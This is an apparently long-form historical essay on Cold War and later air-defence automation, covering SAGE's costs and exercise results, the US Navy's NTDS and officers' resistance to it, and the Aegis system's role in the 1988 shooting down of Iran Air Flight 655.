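The Air Defense Command had wanted a different system, which the University of Michigan was adapting from a British naval display system so that radar stations could exchange data electronically. The Michigan system would have left control of the battle to about 25 local centres, while Lincoln's design concentrated it in fewer than ten. The command's head, General Benjamin Chidlaw, thought the Michigan system could be ready in 1955 and planned to test it around the Great Lakes. In May 1953 Partridge, then in charge of Air Force research, told Chidlaw that the Air Force was backing Lincoln alone "for reasons which will not be enumerated here". A research command had overruled the system's future users, unlike at Biggin Hill, where the officers who would use the new method had worked it out themselves.

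The Air Defense Command nevertheless prepared thoroughly. In June 1955 it set up an experimental unit, the 4620th Air Defense Wing, next to Lincoln Laboratory to supervise the programming. Air Force crews began training that year at IBM's plant in Kingston, New York. The command also turned a direction centre in Missouri into a training school.

When SAGE's own staff saw a draft of the operational plan in late 1954, some proposed finishing and testing the first five sectors before continuing with the rest. The planners refused because they did not have time, so the Air Force went on buying computers and pouring concrete before anyone had run a complete direction centre.

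The Army resisted longer. It owned the anti-aircraft missiles around American cities, and the Air Force wanted SAGE to assign a target to each battery. Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen, who commanded the batteries, objected that if an enemy jammed the radars or cut the telephone lines, his men would have no adequate way to divide the targets among themselves. In June 1956 the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, imposed a compromise in which SAGE would control every weapon but send its orders through Missile Master, the Army's own control system. The two systems sent data at different speeds, 1,300 and 750 bits per second, so engineers had to develop a converter.

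### What it cost

In January 1954 the Air Defense Command expected the complete system of 46 direction centres to cost $1.128 billion. That included two computers at each centre, so that one could take over if the other failed, which raised the price of a set from $6.3 million to $11.8 million. Lincoln Laboratory calculates that both computers in a centre were down at the same time for an average of less than four hours a year.

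Later estimates for the whole system usually run from $8 billion to $12 billion, or seven to eleven times the 1954 figure, for half as many centres. The earlier and later estimates probably don't cover the same things. IBM's computers account for only about $500 million, and the higher totals seem to include much of the network around them. Lincoln Laboratory says only that SAGE cost more than the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion.

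Running costs were easy to underestimate. In 1956 the Air Force told Congress that telephone lines for the finished system might cost more than $200 million a year, which astonished the House Appropriations Committee. A bulk discount reduced the expected cost to $148 million a year. At that rate, the lines would have cost more than the entire 1954 estimate in under eight years.

### The one-quarter figure

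Histories of SAGE often repeat that it would have stopped only about a quarter of Soviet bombers. The figure comes from Operation Sky Shield, three exercises held between 1960 and 1962. Civil aircraft across the continent were grounded while American bombers, and some British ones, acted as Soviet attackers. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, sent the results to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in a secret report, and most of them became public in 1997. Roger Mola's 2002 magazine article, available on the Smithsonian site, draws on those results and gives the figure as "no more than one-fourth".

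Mola does not link the figure to any one of the three exercises. *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*, from the Air National Guard's 142nd Wing, applies it to the second exercise and gives only "later disclosures" as the source, so it probably repeats the same number and does not independently confirm it.

The other results make it plausible. Nearly half of the low-flying bombers escaped detection, and 40 per cent of all detected aircraft later escaped tracking. If that 40 per cent also applied to low-flying bombers, the defenders kept track of only about 30 per cent of them, and some fighters would then have missed. SAGE tracked aircraft for less than a third of the distance they flew within radar range. The bombers also dropped chaff, metal-coated strands that fill radar screens with false echoes, which confused the system so badly that operators had to track by hand.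 Mickelsen had worried about jamming five years earlier.

General Laurence Kuter, who commanded NORAD, said that flight-safety rules and the absence of simulated nuclear explosions had distorted many of the results, and that the purpose was to train people, not to keep score. Some of these limits helped the defence, because a real attacker would have flown lower than the exercise allowed and could have destroyed radar stations. The figure also covers the whole defence, including the radars. They caused some of the failure, since a computer cannot track a bomber that no radar has detected.

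It is hard to say how much SAGE improved on manual plotting. In late 1950, critics thought the manual network then under construction would stop between 5 and 30 per cent of attackers, and the 1961 figure of a quarter falls within that range. But the bombers of 1961 were faster, so manual plotting would probably have done worse against them than in 1950. The Summer Study had hoped for 60 to 70 per cent.

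Whether stopping a quarter of the bombers was enough depends on the weapons they carried. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in 1953 that a defence that stopped 25 per cent would be highly capable, and that the Germans had lost only 6 to 8 per cent of their bombers in the Battle of Britain. Those losses mattered because the same crews had to attack repeatedly. The first Sky Shield had 310 attacking bombers. If a quarter had been stopped, more than 230 would still have reached their targets, and with nuclear bombs they would not have needed to attack again.

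### Success or lock-in

SAGE did influence the American bomber crews who flew against it in exercises. Johnson (2025), in *Operation Sky Shield*, finds that the exercises exposed weaknesses in the bomber force's tactics. The force gave up high-altitude formations, sent aircraft in singly at low level and cancelled planned high-altitude bombers. The defences were therefore good enough at high altitude to worry professionals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Air Defense* goes further and counts defence against bombers, with SAGE at its centre, among America's military advantages in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union did still have bombers to send, but the argument relies on what the network was designed to do, and the Sky Shield exercises had just shown that it fell far short of that.

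The Air Force was also told early that the main threat would shift from bombers to missiles. In October 1952, a year before the government approved automation, Chidlaw suggested that the Summer Study's system should be designed to counter ballistic missiles rather than bombers. By November 1958 the Air Defense Command was proposing to put new computers underground, because a missile could destroy a direction centre before any bomber arrived, but the Air Force carried on with the surface sites. When congressmen asked in 1957 whether SAGE was too slow to be useful, most Air Force witnesses cited the 1953 decision to build it rather than defending its performance.

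By then, returning to manual control was difficult. Under a July 1958 plan, manual control centres closed as SAGE spread, and when the Air Force later wanted a backup, it put smaller computers at radar stations. It relied on computers for the national air picture, though operators could still track aircraft by hand when chaff filled the screens.

By the end of 1969 the Air Force had closed all but six of the American direction centres. Those six still ran on vacuum tubes, which the Navy's shipboard data system had never used, and the last of them operated until 1983, after a replacement network had come into service. SAGE succeeded as an engineering project but was much less successful as a defence against a nuclear attack. Lock-in partly explains why the Air Force finished the network after the threat had begun to change, and why it kept such old computers for so long, but the country also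 still needed someone to watch its airspace in peacetime. SAGE was better suited to that job, because airliners file flight plans and do not drop chaff to confuse radar.

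## The Naval Tactical Data System, 1956 to 1975

The Naval Tactical Data System, or NTDS, was a set of shipboard computers, screens and radio links that helped US Navy ships defend themselves against air attack. It did at sea much of what SAGE did on land. The Navy began developing it in 1956 and tested it on three ships in 1961. The Navy's top leaders wanted it quickly, but many of the officers who would use it did not want it. In 1962 some future captains of new warships told the project office that they would go to sea with the system switched off. Boslaugh reports this in *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*. He was one of the system's assistant project officers, and most of the evidence about the resistance comes from him.

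### Grease pencils

By the end of the Second World War, American warships ran their air defence from a combat information center, a darkened room where sailors turned radar readings into a picture for the officers in charge. The practice was common enough that the U.S. Navy had a handbook for it, the *CIC Manual* (1945). Sailors read each blip off a radar screen, marked it on a backlit table and worked out the aircraft's course and speed from successive marks. Others, wearing headsets, copied the tracks in grease pencil onto a large sheet of transparent plastic. They stood behind it and wrote backwards so that the officers in front could read it.

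In the Second World War, no ship could plot every aircraft in a large attack, so each took a wedge of the sky and read its plots to the other ships over voice radio. In October 1945 Admiral Ernest King, the Navy's wartime chief, complained that the resulting display was "slow, complicated and incomplete" and that crews could handle only a few raids at once. John Connally, who became Secretary of the Navy in 1961, directed a task force's fighters during the war. In one mass kamikaze attack the plotters were so close to collapse that he had to stop directing the overall battle and guide a single pair of fighters himself.

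Jets then almost doubled the speed of attacking aircraft. Exercises in the early 1950s convinced the Navy's leaders that the fleet could not cope with a massed attack by jets and missiles. They kept this finding Top Secret, so many officers who later opposed NTDS did not know why their superiors were in such a hurry.

The Navy had already tried several other machines. *Case Study of the Development of the Naval Tactical Data System* (Graf, 1964) describes a British display system that the Navy bought and tested. It became unwieldy as engineers increased the number of targets it could handle. A system from the Naval Research Laboratory was not accurate enough. Researchers at the University of Illinois proposed digital computers, but these were so large that one "master ship" would have had to do the calculations for the whole fleet. The Navy rejected the idea because the other ships could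 not have worked alone.

### One picture for every ship

In 1955 Commander Irvin McNally, a radar specialist, proposed putting computers on every large warship and building them with transistors instead of vacuum tubes. According to Boslaugh's *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System*, a senior MIT scientist who had worked on SAGE read the plan and replied that either he or McNally was wrong. McNally was right about the size. The Navy's computer was about as big as a large refrigerator, and two of them had roughly the processing power of one SAGE computer while using 5,000 watts instead of 1.5 million.

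As in SAGE, an operator picked out a blip on the screen and the computer turned it into a track. On a ship, however, the operator had to keep marking the aircraft's new positions by hand. A symbol showed whether the aircraft was friendly, hostile or unknown. A radio data link sent the track to the computers on other ships, and it appeared on their screens without anyone having to report it by voice. Smaller ships had no computer, but could receive the tracks on a teletype printer and plot them by hand.

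The computer also ranked hostile aircraft by threat and recommended a particular ship's missiles or guns, or a particular fighter, to engage each one. Like SAGE, it calculated the fighter's course but could not fire anything.

The designers assumed that ships would take damage, so every ship had at least two identical computers. If one failed, the other carried on with fewer functions. Any ship could also take over control of the data link. This angered some senior officers, who thought that "net control" sounded like command of the task force and did not want the captain of a frigate to have it. (American frigates of the time were large ships, almost the size of cruisers.)

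The Navy authorised development of the system in April 1956, according to Boslaugh's *Building the U.S. Navy's First Seagoing Digital System*. The project had about five years to do work that normally took thirteen or fourteen. Tests of the complete experimental system began on shore in San Diego in April 1959, which is a reasonable date to use for the first working demonstration.

### The objections

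In May 1961, with the three test ships already in the shipyards, the commander of the Pacific Fleet asked for a briefing on rumours about the project. His staff feared that the ships would return to the fleet late, then have to go back to the yards to have the computers removed. Commander Joseph Stoutenburgh of the project office flew to Hawaii to answer their concerns. Boslaugh's *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS* bases its account of the meeting on a letter Stoutenburgh wrote in 1988.

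Reliability experts had told the staff that a machine with so many parts would run for only a few minutes before something failed. Stoutenburgh replied that the equipment in San Diego had rarely failed, and that technicians usually repaired it in about 15 minutes. Results from the test ships later supported him. Boslaugh's *Testing the Naval Tactical Data System* reports that the ships' computers ran for an average of 1,500 hours between failures, against a goal of 200.

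Critics also said that sailors could not understand or maintain digital equipment. Commander Edward Svendsen, who ran the project, knew they could because he had watched sailors master the Navy's codebreaking computers, but he could not say so because those computers were secret. The Navy created a new trade, the data system technician, and trained about 75 enlisted sailors on the experimental system. During the sea test, Svendsen let only the ships' own technicians maintain the equipment, and all three captains concluded that they could manage with fewer technicians. However, the Navy had picked the best volunteers, so the test is weaker evidence of what an ordinary crew could do. The Navy trained some officers just as thoroughly. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Recollections Of the Late Rear Adm Peter Cullins* (2022) records that Cullins was one of four officers on the Navy's first course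 in operational programming, and trained for a year before joining the carrier *Oriskany*, one of the test ships.

Others warned that ships with NTDS could not work with ships that lacked it. Stoutenburgh answered that NTDS ships would keep all their normal voice radio circuits and could still talk to any other ship.

The staff's last worry was that the combat information center would be helpless when the computers failed. The designers had planned for this. Each console could also work as an ordinary radar display without a computer, and the plotting boards, status boards and plastic screens stayed in the room. A captain could therefore accept NTDS without depending on it entirely. But the fallback was the old method of plotting with grease pencils, and the secret exercises had shown that crews using it could not cope with a massed jet attack. Crews would do even worse if they had lost their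 speed at manual plotting.

Some captains objected to taking orders from a computer, and no fallback could satisfy them. The project office told them that NTDS was an aid to their judgement and would never fire their weapons on its own. It did not tell them that a captain who refused to switch it on would probably lose his command. Early use of the system is therefore weak evidence that officers trusted it.

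It is uncertain how widespread the opposition was. Boslaugh says that 95 per cent of senior naval officers were against NTDS, but gives no source for the figure. He relies heavily on letters from and interviews with former colleagues, so he presents the opponents mainly as their adversaries remembered them. The project's success also seems more impressive if the opposition was large and stubborn. Graf was an outsider, but he too interviewed mostly people who had built the system, and he was studying how they used their engineers. According to a notice on Boslaugh's chapter about the design, someone has submitted a response to some of its claims. Scepticism was in any case reasonable in 1961. Looking back on NTDS and a similar Canadian project, IEEE-USA InSight calls them an "enormous gamble".

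### The sea test

The project team wanted to use an aircraft carrier for the test, but the Navy had only 13 attack carriers, and the one used would be out of service for almost a year. When Vice Admiral H. G. Hopwood, commander of the Pacific Fleet, held a vote with his staff, he was the only one in favour. He overruled the four who voted against, and the carrier *Oriskany* entered the shipyard in March 1961.

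By September *Oriskany* and the new frigates *King* and *Mahan* had their equipment, and the test ran from October 1961 to 1 April 1962. The programs had worked well on shore, but at sea they crashed repeatedly once the number of tracks rose and the crews connected other ship systems. Programmers in San Diego corrected errors overnight, and an aircraft flew new tapes to *Oriskany* each morning. Svendsen wanted a few more months to find the faults, but an extension would have disrupted the ships' later deployments and helped the critics who wanted to cancel the project.

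One fault was that the data link produced duplicate tracks for the same aircraft. Ships estimated their own positions much less accurately than their radars measured the positions of aircraft. When two ships' position estimates were off by a few miles, each ship saw the other's track in one place and its own radar blip for the same aircraft in another, so it started a second track. Sometimes the system held three tracks for one aircraft. The programmers wrote a routine called gridlock, which used radar measurements between the ships to correct their relative positions, and the duplicate tracks disappeared.

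Spare computers did not protect a ship from program errors. *Oriskany*'s whole system stopped every few days, including a few times in the middle of a mock mass attack. After weeks of searching, programmers found a single wrong instruction in a rarely used part of the program. It set the clock in one computer to zero, which halted that computer and then the other two.

Towards the end of the test, the system ran for three or four hours at a time. The final report recorded at least one program failure a day, and sometimes three or four. NTDS broke down often, as critics had predicted, but not for the reason they had given. Rear Admiral Charles Bergen, head of the Navy's independent test command, wrote that he would have had to reject the system if the equipment had performed as badly as the programs. He recommended provisional approval because he expected the programs' faults to be fixed eventually.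 The ships deployed to the western Pacific with these programs in June 1962, three years after the first shore tests, and the Navy approved NTDS for full service in March 1963.

The officer who ran the test, Chandler Swallow, reported that when NTDS worked, it was about ten times faster and more accurate than manual plotting. He was comparing it with the results of earlier exercises, not with a manual team facing the same attack. Swallow had worked in the Navy staff office that sponsored NTDS, and the admiral who chose him, William Irvin, had been the system's sponsor there. Boslaugh concedes that this looks like a conflict of interest, but argues that senior leaders wanted to find every fault so that they could fix it. The report's long list of failures partly supports his argument. In 1964, a more independent judge, Rear Admiral Bernard Strean, who led three nuclear-powered ships with NTDS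 around the world, called the system "the single greatest step forward in tactical direction since the invention of Radar".

### Waiting for the shipyards

The Navy ordered more sets before it had the test results. In September 1960 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, ordered sets for the carrier *Enterprise* and the cruiser *Long Beach*, whose new radars needed digital displays. In early 1962, with the test still running, the Navy decided to equip 17 more ships. The later figures come from Boslaugh's *Legacy of NTDS*.

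| Date | Spread of NTDS |
|---|---|
| September 1961 | Three test ships fitted |
| Early 1962 | Equipment for 17 more ships ordered |
| End of 1965 | 10 ships at sea, 22 installations under way, 33 more ships authorised |
| December 1966 | 15 ships in operation |
| 1967 to 1975 | Refits of 17 older frigates |

If the Navy planned to equip the 65 ships in the 1965 figures, fewer than a quarter of them had NTDS at the end of 1966, more than seven years after the first shore tests. The ten ships at sea with the system at the end of 1965 presumably included the three test ships as well as *Enterprise* and *Long Beach*, so only about five of the 17 ordered in 1962 would have been ready.

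Shipyard work slowed adoption more than computer production did. The manufacturer, Univac, was delivering the production model five months after the sea test ended. Workers then had to run cables hundreds of feet long through a big ship and connect the computers to its radars and weapons. On *Long Beach*, this took eight months. The Navy installed the system on carriers at their next scheduled shipyard visit and on new ships during construction. *Chicago*, the first ship with a production set, was a wartime cruiser that had entered the yard in July 1959 for a conversion lasting four and a half years.

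A system that missed its place in this queue had to wait for the next ship. In late 1962 the plan was to put a new radar and a new version of NTDS first on *Jouett*, due in December 1966. Rear Admiral Eli Reich, who managed the Navy's ship-launched missiles, wanted them on the frigate *Wainwright*, due in January 1966, so he gave both projects extra money and cut about eleven months from their schedules. Fleet officers' opinions had little effect on the pace of adoption by then. Boslaugh writes that they were comfortable with NTDS by late 1965, yet the frigate refits were due to take until 1975.

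### Moving the firing key

The first NTDS ships had two systems for choosing targets. NTDS sent the most dangerous tracks to the older weapons direction equipment, which had its own consoles and circuits for following about eight targets. One officer at this equipment assigned each target to a missile or gun system, and another fired the missiles. The Navy kept the older equipment because NTDS was still unproven, and the ship could still use its weapons if NTDS failed.

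The duplicate system was heavy, needed extra crew and added a delay of seconds whenever a target passed from one system to the other. In May 1960, more than a year before the sea test, Stoutenburgh proposed removing it from future ships. On a frigate, two NTDS consoles, a control panel and a signal converter could replace five consoles, six large cabinets and an older converter. This would remove 7,000 pounds from high in the ship, where weight reduces stability, and two fewer people would be needed in battle. The board that decided what went into new ships agreed, provided the extra program fitted into the existing computers.

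An officer at an NTDS console would use the new panel, which held the firing key, to select, load and launch the missiles. The Bureau of Naval Weapons had always controlled this equipment and resented losing it to the Bureau of Ships. Some Naval Weapons officers demanded that Lieutenant Commander Joseph Randolph, who was designing the change, promise in writing to resign from the Navy if he failed, and he sent the letter.

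The computers' memory was almost full, so *Wainwright*'s future captain, Robert Foreman, went through the program, ranked its functions by necessity, and asked the programmers to delete the least necessary ones until the weapons module fitted. The module's future users had also helped test it on shore. In September 1965 the program ran without errors after three days of testing on the ship, and in three months of firing trials in 1966 the crew destroyed six targets.

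*Wainwright* therefore relied on NTDS in a way the test ships had not. If both computers stopped, its crew could still plot aircraft by hand but had no separate weapons consoles to use. The Navy put the same arrangement into the frigates it refitted from 1967, so this reliance also spread only as fast as the shipyards could work. A person still had to turn a key to fire, and automatic firing came only with the later Aegis ships.

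### Off Vietnam

From 1966 the Navy kept a ship about 30 miles off North Vietnam to identify and follow every aircraft in an area of some 50,000 square miles, about 100 on average and sometimes more than 300. According to Boslaugh, in *The Naval Tactical Data System in Combat*, the first ships assigned were converted wartime cruisers with manual plots, and the traffic overwhelmed them. *Chicago*, which had NTDS, took over on 15 June 1966 and handled the traffic. It was also a converted wartime cruiser, so the type of ship probably doesn't explain the difference. After that, the Navy assigned the job only to ships with NTDS.

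The Navy had come to rely on the system for this task about four years after the test ships first deployed. The amount of traffic made the system necessary in a way that no order to use computers could have. Boslaugh says the shared picture also led senior officers to ask fewer questions and intervene less, because they could see which ship was dealing with which aircraft.

An NTDS operator could follow about five aircraft accurately, so a frigate with six operators could manage around 30. Ships shared the work over the data link, but even five frigates and a radar aircraft could follow 200 at best. In the summer of 1966, captains on the station asked for a device that would enter friendly aircraft automatically, using their replies to the ship's IFF signals. The frigate *Belknap* tried one in late 1967, five years after captains had threatened to leave the computer off, and its captain reported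 that the device was "now considered absolutely essential".

### The computer's advice

There is much less evidence that officers came to depend on the system's recommendations. Senior officers who visited the ships during the 1961 test tried the threat-evaluation program and were usually uneasy, saying that it meant giving up their judgement to a machine. Swallow decided that the real problem was speed, because the recommendation appeared before they had lifted a finger from the button. He thought they would have been happier if the computer had seemed to think for a while. He had to keep reminding them that they could reject the answer, or add new information and ask again. Their reaction resembles algorithm aversion, but nobody recorded whether the computer's choices were better than theirs.

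In the mid-1960s the Navy gave crews a way to unload parts of the program when memory ran short. Boslaugh gives the example of a ship in peacetime with many aircraft to follow. Its crew always needed tracking but could do without advice on threats for a time, so it could unload threat evaluation to make room for more tracks and reload it from tape when needed.

On the night of 19 July 1972, the frigate *Biddle* was off North Vietnam. Translators on board were listening to enemy radio, and they told Lieutenant Ralph Muse to check the area south of Hanoi. Two aircraft were flying straight at the ship. They were within nine miles before the captain could reach the combat information center, and Muse had no time to ask the fleet for permission. He ordered two missiles fired, and one of the aircraft disappeared from the radar. In Boslaugh's account, Muse acted on the translators' warning and the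 tracks on the screen. Boslaugh mentions no recommendation from the computer.

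## Aegis and the shooting down of Iran Air 655

Aegis is a combat system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. The US Navy has used it since 1983 to defend its ships against air attack, a job that the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) did on older ships. NTDS could only recommend a weapon, whereas a captain can allow Aegis to fire. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly, and the captain himself decided to fire.

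### What Aegis automates

Aegis detects aircraft with its SPY-1 radar, then starts and updates tracks without the hand-marking that NTDS needed. Its computers combine the tracks with IFF replies and reports from other ships, and rank the threats. When the crew engages a target, the computers assign a launcher and an illuminator, a radar whose reflections from the target guide the missile.

By entering rules in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine, captains decide how much Aegis does on its own. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists several rules active on *Vincennes*. One made the system send each track an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge once a minute. Another labelled an unidentified aircraft an assumed enemy if it flew above 55,000 feet at more than 1,150 knots, which no airliner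 of Iran Air 655's type could do.

Rules of this kind can also cover firing. In the most manual setting, the crew orders every step. In the middle settings, the system prepares the engagement and a person approves the shot. In the most automatic setting, Auto-Special, the system fires at any track that meets the captain's conditions unless somebody stops it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, counts Aegis among the weapons that can engage without a person triggering each shot.

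That setting amounts to delegation only on ships whose captains use it. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander, describes requiring an operator's permission as standard peacetime practice. Captains also have a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch, which disables the launchers.

### From test ship to fleet

The Navy began the Aegis programme in the 1960s and took a working version to sea in 1974 on a test ship, *Norton Sound*. The first Aegis cruiser, *Ticonderoga*, entered service about nine years later, in January 1983. NTDS had gone from shore tests to its first deployment in three years, partly because the Navy could fit it into existing ships. Aegis needed large fixed radar panels, so it spread only as fast as shipyards delivered new ships. Ten Aegis cruisers were in service by July 1988, and about half of the eventual 27 by the end of 1989.

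For each ship, the fourth date, when the older method ended, was probably the same as the first. No team plotting with grease pencils could have kept up with the SPY-1 radar, so an Aegis crew relied on its computers for the air picture from the day the ship entered service.

### The morning of 3 July 1988

The Navy began escorting tankers in 1987, during the Iran-Iraq war. In May of that year an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit the frigate *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then told its captains they did not have to wait for an attack before firing. During a battle with American ships in April 1988, Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. In late June Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter there, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

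On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at the cruiser's helicopter. *Vincennes* and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* approached the boats and opened fire at 10.13 Iranian time. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes, radio recordings and the crew's testimony. Distances here are in nautical miles.

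| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10.17 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, civilian code 6760 | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders required for every flight from Iran |
| 10.18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet; track number changed from 4474 to 4131 | Several operators called up the track |
| 10.20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | Identification supervisor reported a military code and a possible F-14 |
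| 10.21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching; one officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft |
| 10.22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain held fire; an operator later recalled reporting a descent |
| 10.23 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet | Repeated reports that the aircraft was descending |
| 10.24.05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | Captain turned the firing key |
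| 10.24.43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | First missile hit |

The captain, Will Rogers, was also directing the gun battle. At 10.20 one of his two main guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointing at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the consoles. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He could not wait much longer, since Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 miles and his own defences were less effective inside ten. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

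*Vincennes* sent repeated warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies. The pilots never answered, and Fogarty thought they were probably too busy with the climb to monitor the civilian frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

Firing took several deliberate steps. The officer at the air-warfare console had to choose a weapon and authorise an illuminator, but he kept pressing the wrong buttons. The missile operator requested an illuminator more than twenty times before the system assigned one. The officer found the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key. Aegis could not fire until the crew completed these steps, so it was not firing faster than they could follow.

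### The code, the track number and the altitude

IFF replies carry numbered codes. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, Flight 655 sent only its Mode III code, 6760. The identification supervisor was watching a separate indicator, which showed replies from the distance he had set. He selected the airliner as it took off and left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds. Because the setting did not follow the aircraft, the indicator still showed replies from Bandar Abbas after the airliner had left. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent Mode II code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far.

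The track number was another possible source of confusion. *Vincennes* first numbered the airliner 4474, while the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, numbered it 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks and kept 4131. Three minutes later, the British warship *Manchester* used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on *Vincennes* who then entered 4474 would have seen data for the wrong aircraft.

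One operator called up the number 4474 for five seconds at 10.22. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but somebody could still have entered the old number, 4474. The tapes did not record what Rogers and his two senior officers called up on their displays. A reading from the other aircraft could therefore have started the talk of a descent, although there is no direct evidence that it did.

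Most reports that the aircraft was descending came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who repeated them at every gap on a crowded voice circuit. His own screen showed the altitude rising. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had confused altitude with distance, which was falling, or had called out distances that others took for altitudes. Several crew members later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one man's memory of that figure to 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreck was falling through that height.

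The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. The aircraft was actually climbing inside the corridor at less than 475 miles an hour.

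### Why the captain fired

When Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *blaming men not machines* reported that overwrought sailors had misread accurate radar data. Fogarty had asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why, and they attributed the errors to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator believed an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously distorted any data that did not fit. They arrived after the hearings had closed, so their diagnosis depends on what the crew said afterwards, but it does explain why a crew member reported a descent while looking at rising altitude readings.

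Nobody corrected him, for reasons other than stress. Rogers had moved the job of advising him on air threats from the usual coordinator to a more senior officer, who also had to talk to the task force by radio. That left an inexperienced officer at the coordinator's console and removed a check on the reports. The senior adviser had the correct altitude on a screen in front of him but did not look at it. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he had found reliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that he was the officer the Pentagon faulted for passing on information without verifying it.

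The design of the displays made such checks harder. Rogers and his advisers faced four large screens, each 42 inches square, which showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but not its current altitude. To find the altitude, an officer had to read a small table of figures on his console, then check it again later to see whether the aircraft was climbing. One large screen showed the 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. Flight 655 was about three miles from the centre, well inside the corridor, but Rogers counted its distance from the line as suspicious. An operator had also mistakenly labelled the track "F-14", and the label appeared on the large screens next to accurate radar data.

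Crowe and General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. He also argued that Rogers would have treated the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 report, since every flight from Iran started with the label "assumed enemy". If Crowe was right, a better display would probably not have saved the airliner. Crist ordered the labelling rule corrected.

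The encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655* records that other analysts blame an overly aggressive captain. *Vincennes* entered Iranian waters during the gun battle, and much of the pressure on the crew came from a fight that Rogers had asked permission to start. Before agreeing, the task force commander made him confirm that the boats were not leaving. But Fogarty accepted that the Iranians had fired first and that the rules allowed pursuit of a continuing threat. Rogers also let the aircraft come well inside the distance at which he had permission to fire, which does not suggest he was eager to shoot it down.

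The radar on *Sides* showed the same climbing aircraft. Two of the ship's crew identified the aircraft as a civilian flight, and the captain judged that it was no threat. The comparison is only partial, because the airliner was not flying towards *Sides* and the ship was not under fire.

The crew of *Vincennes* trusted one another's reports over Aegis's data, which is the opposite of automation bias, so undue confidence in the system is a poor explanation for what happened aboard. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Undue confidence better explains why the task force commander agreed to the shot. He had no working data link and could not check the report of an F-14, and Fogarty listed confidence in Aegis among the commander's reasons for agreeing. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever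 advertised that it could.

The most convincing account combines several of these causes. The labelling rule and the gun battle made an attack seem likely, the wrong code seemed to confirm it, and the displays and the reorganised team made the correct altitude easy to miss.

### Displays, training and research

Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way for the IFF indicator to follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted crews to practise telling airliners from attackers, for instance in exercises where some target drones flew airliner routes and used civilian codes. Crowe asked for the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and for a redesign that separated crucial information from the rest.

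The Office of Naval Research then sponsored the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace it to the *Vincennes* and *Stark* incidents. The two crews had made opposite mistakes, since the crew of *Stark* had not fired at an aircraft that was attacking them. Researchers put teams at six linked workstations that imitated the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. They ran simulated air attacks, varying the workload and how ambiguous each aircraft's behaviour was.

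Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that existing equipment served even experienced officers poorly in the first tests. The scenarios were busy peacekeeping missions near a coast, much like those in the Gulf in 1988. The researchers built a prototype display with six modules, based on how experienced people make decisions, either by recognising a familiar pattern or by looking for an explanation that fits the evidence. The crew of *Vincennes* had done the second badly, holding on to an explanation that the aircraft's altitude contradicted.

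In a training experiment from the period, the new methods significantly changed how teams performed, but the level of stress had no conclusive effect. Simulated stress is much milder than combat stress, so the result does not show that stress did no harm on *Vincennes*.

The research took years to produce something a crew could use. The display was still a prototype in 1996, by which time all 27 Aegis cruisers were in service. After seven years of work, Johnston, Paris and Smith were still planning how to study the display and the training together (*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*). McCarthy and colleagues turned the findings into a self-paced course at a time when smaller budgets and crews were shifting more training onto ships.

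### Purchases, automation and the Red Sea

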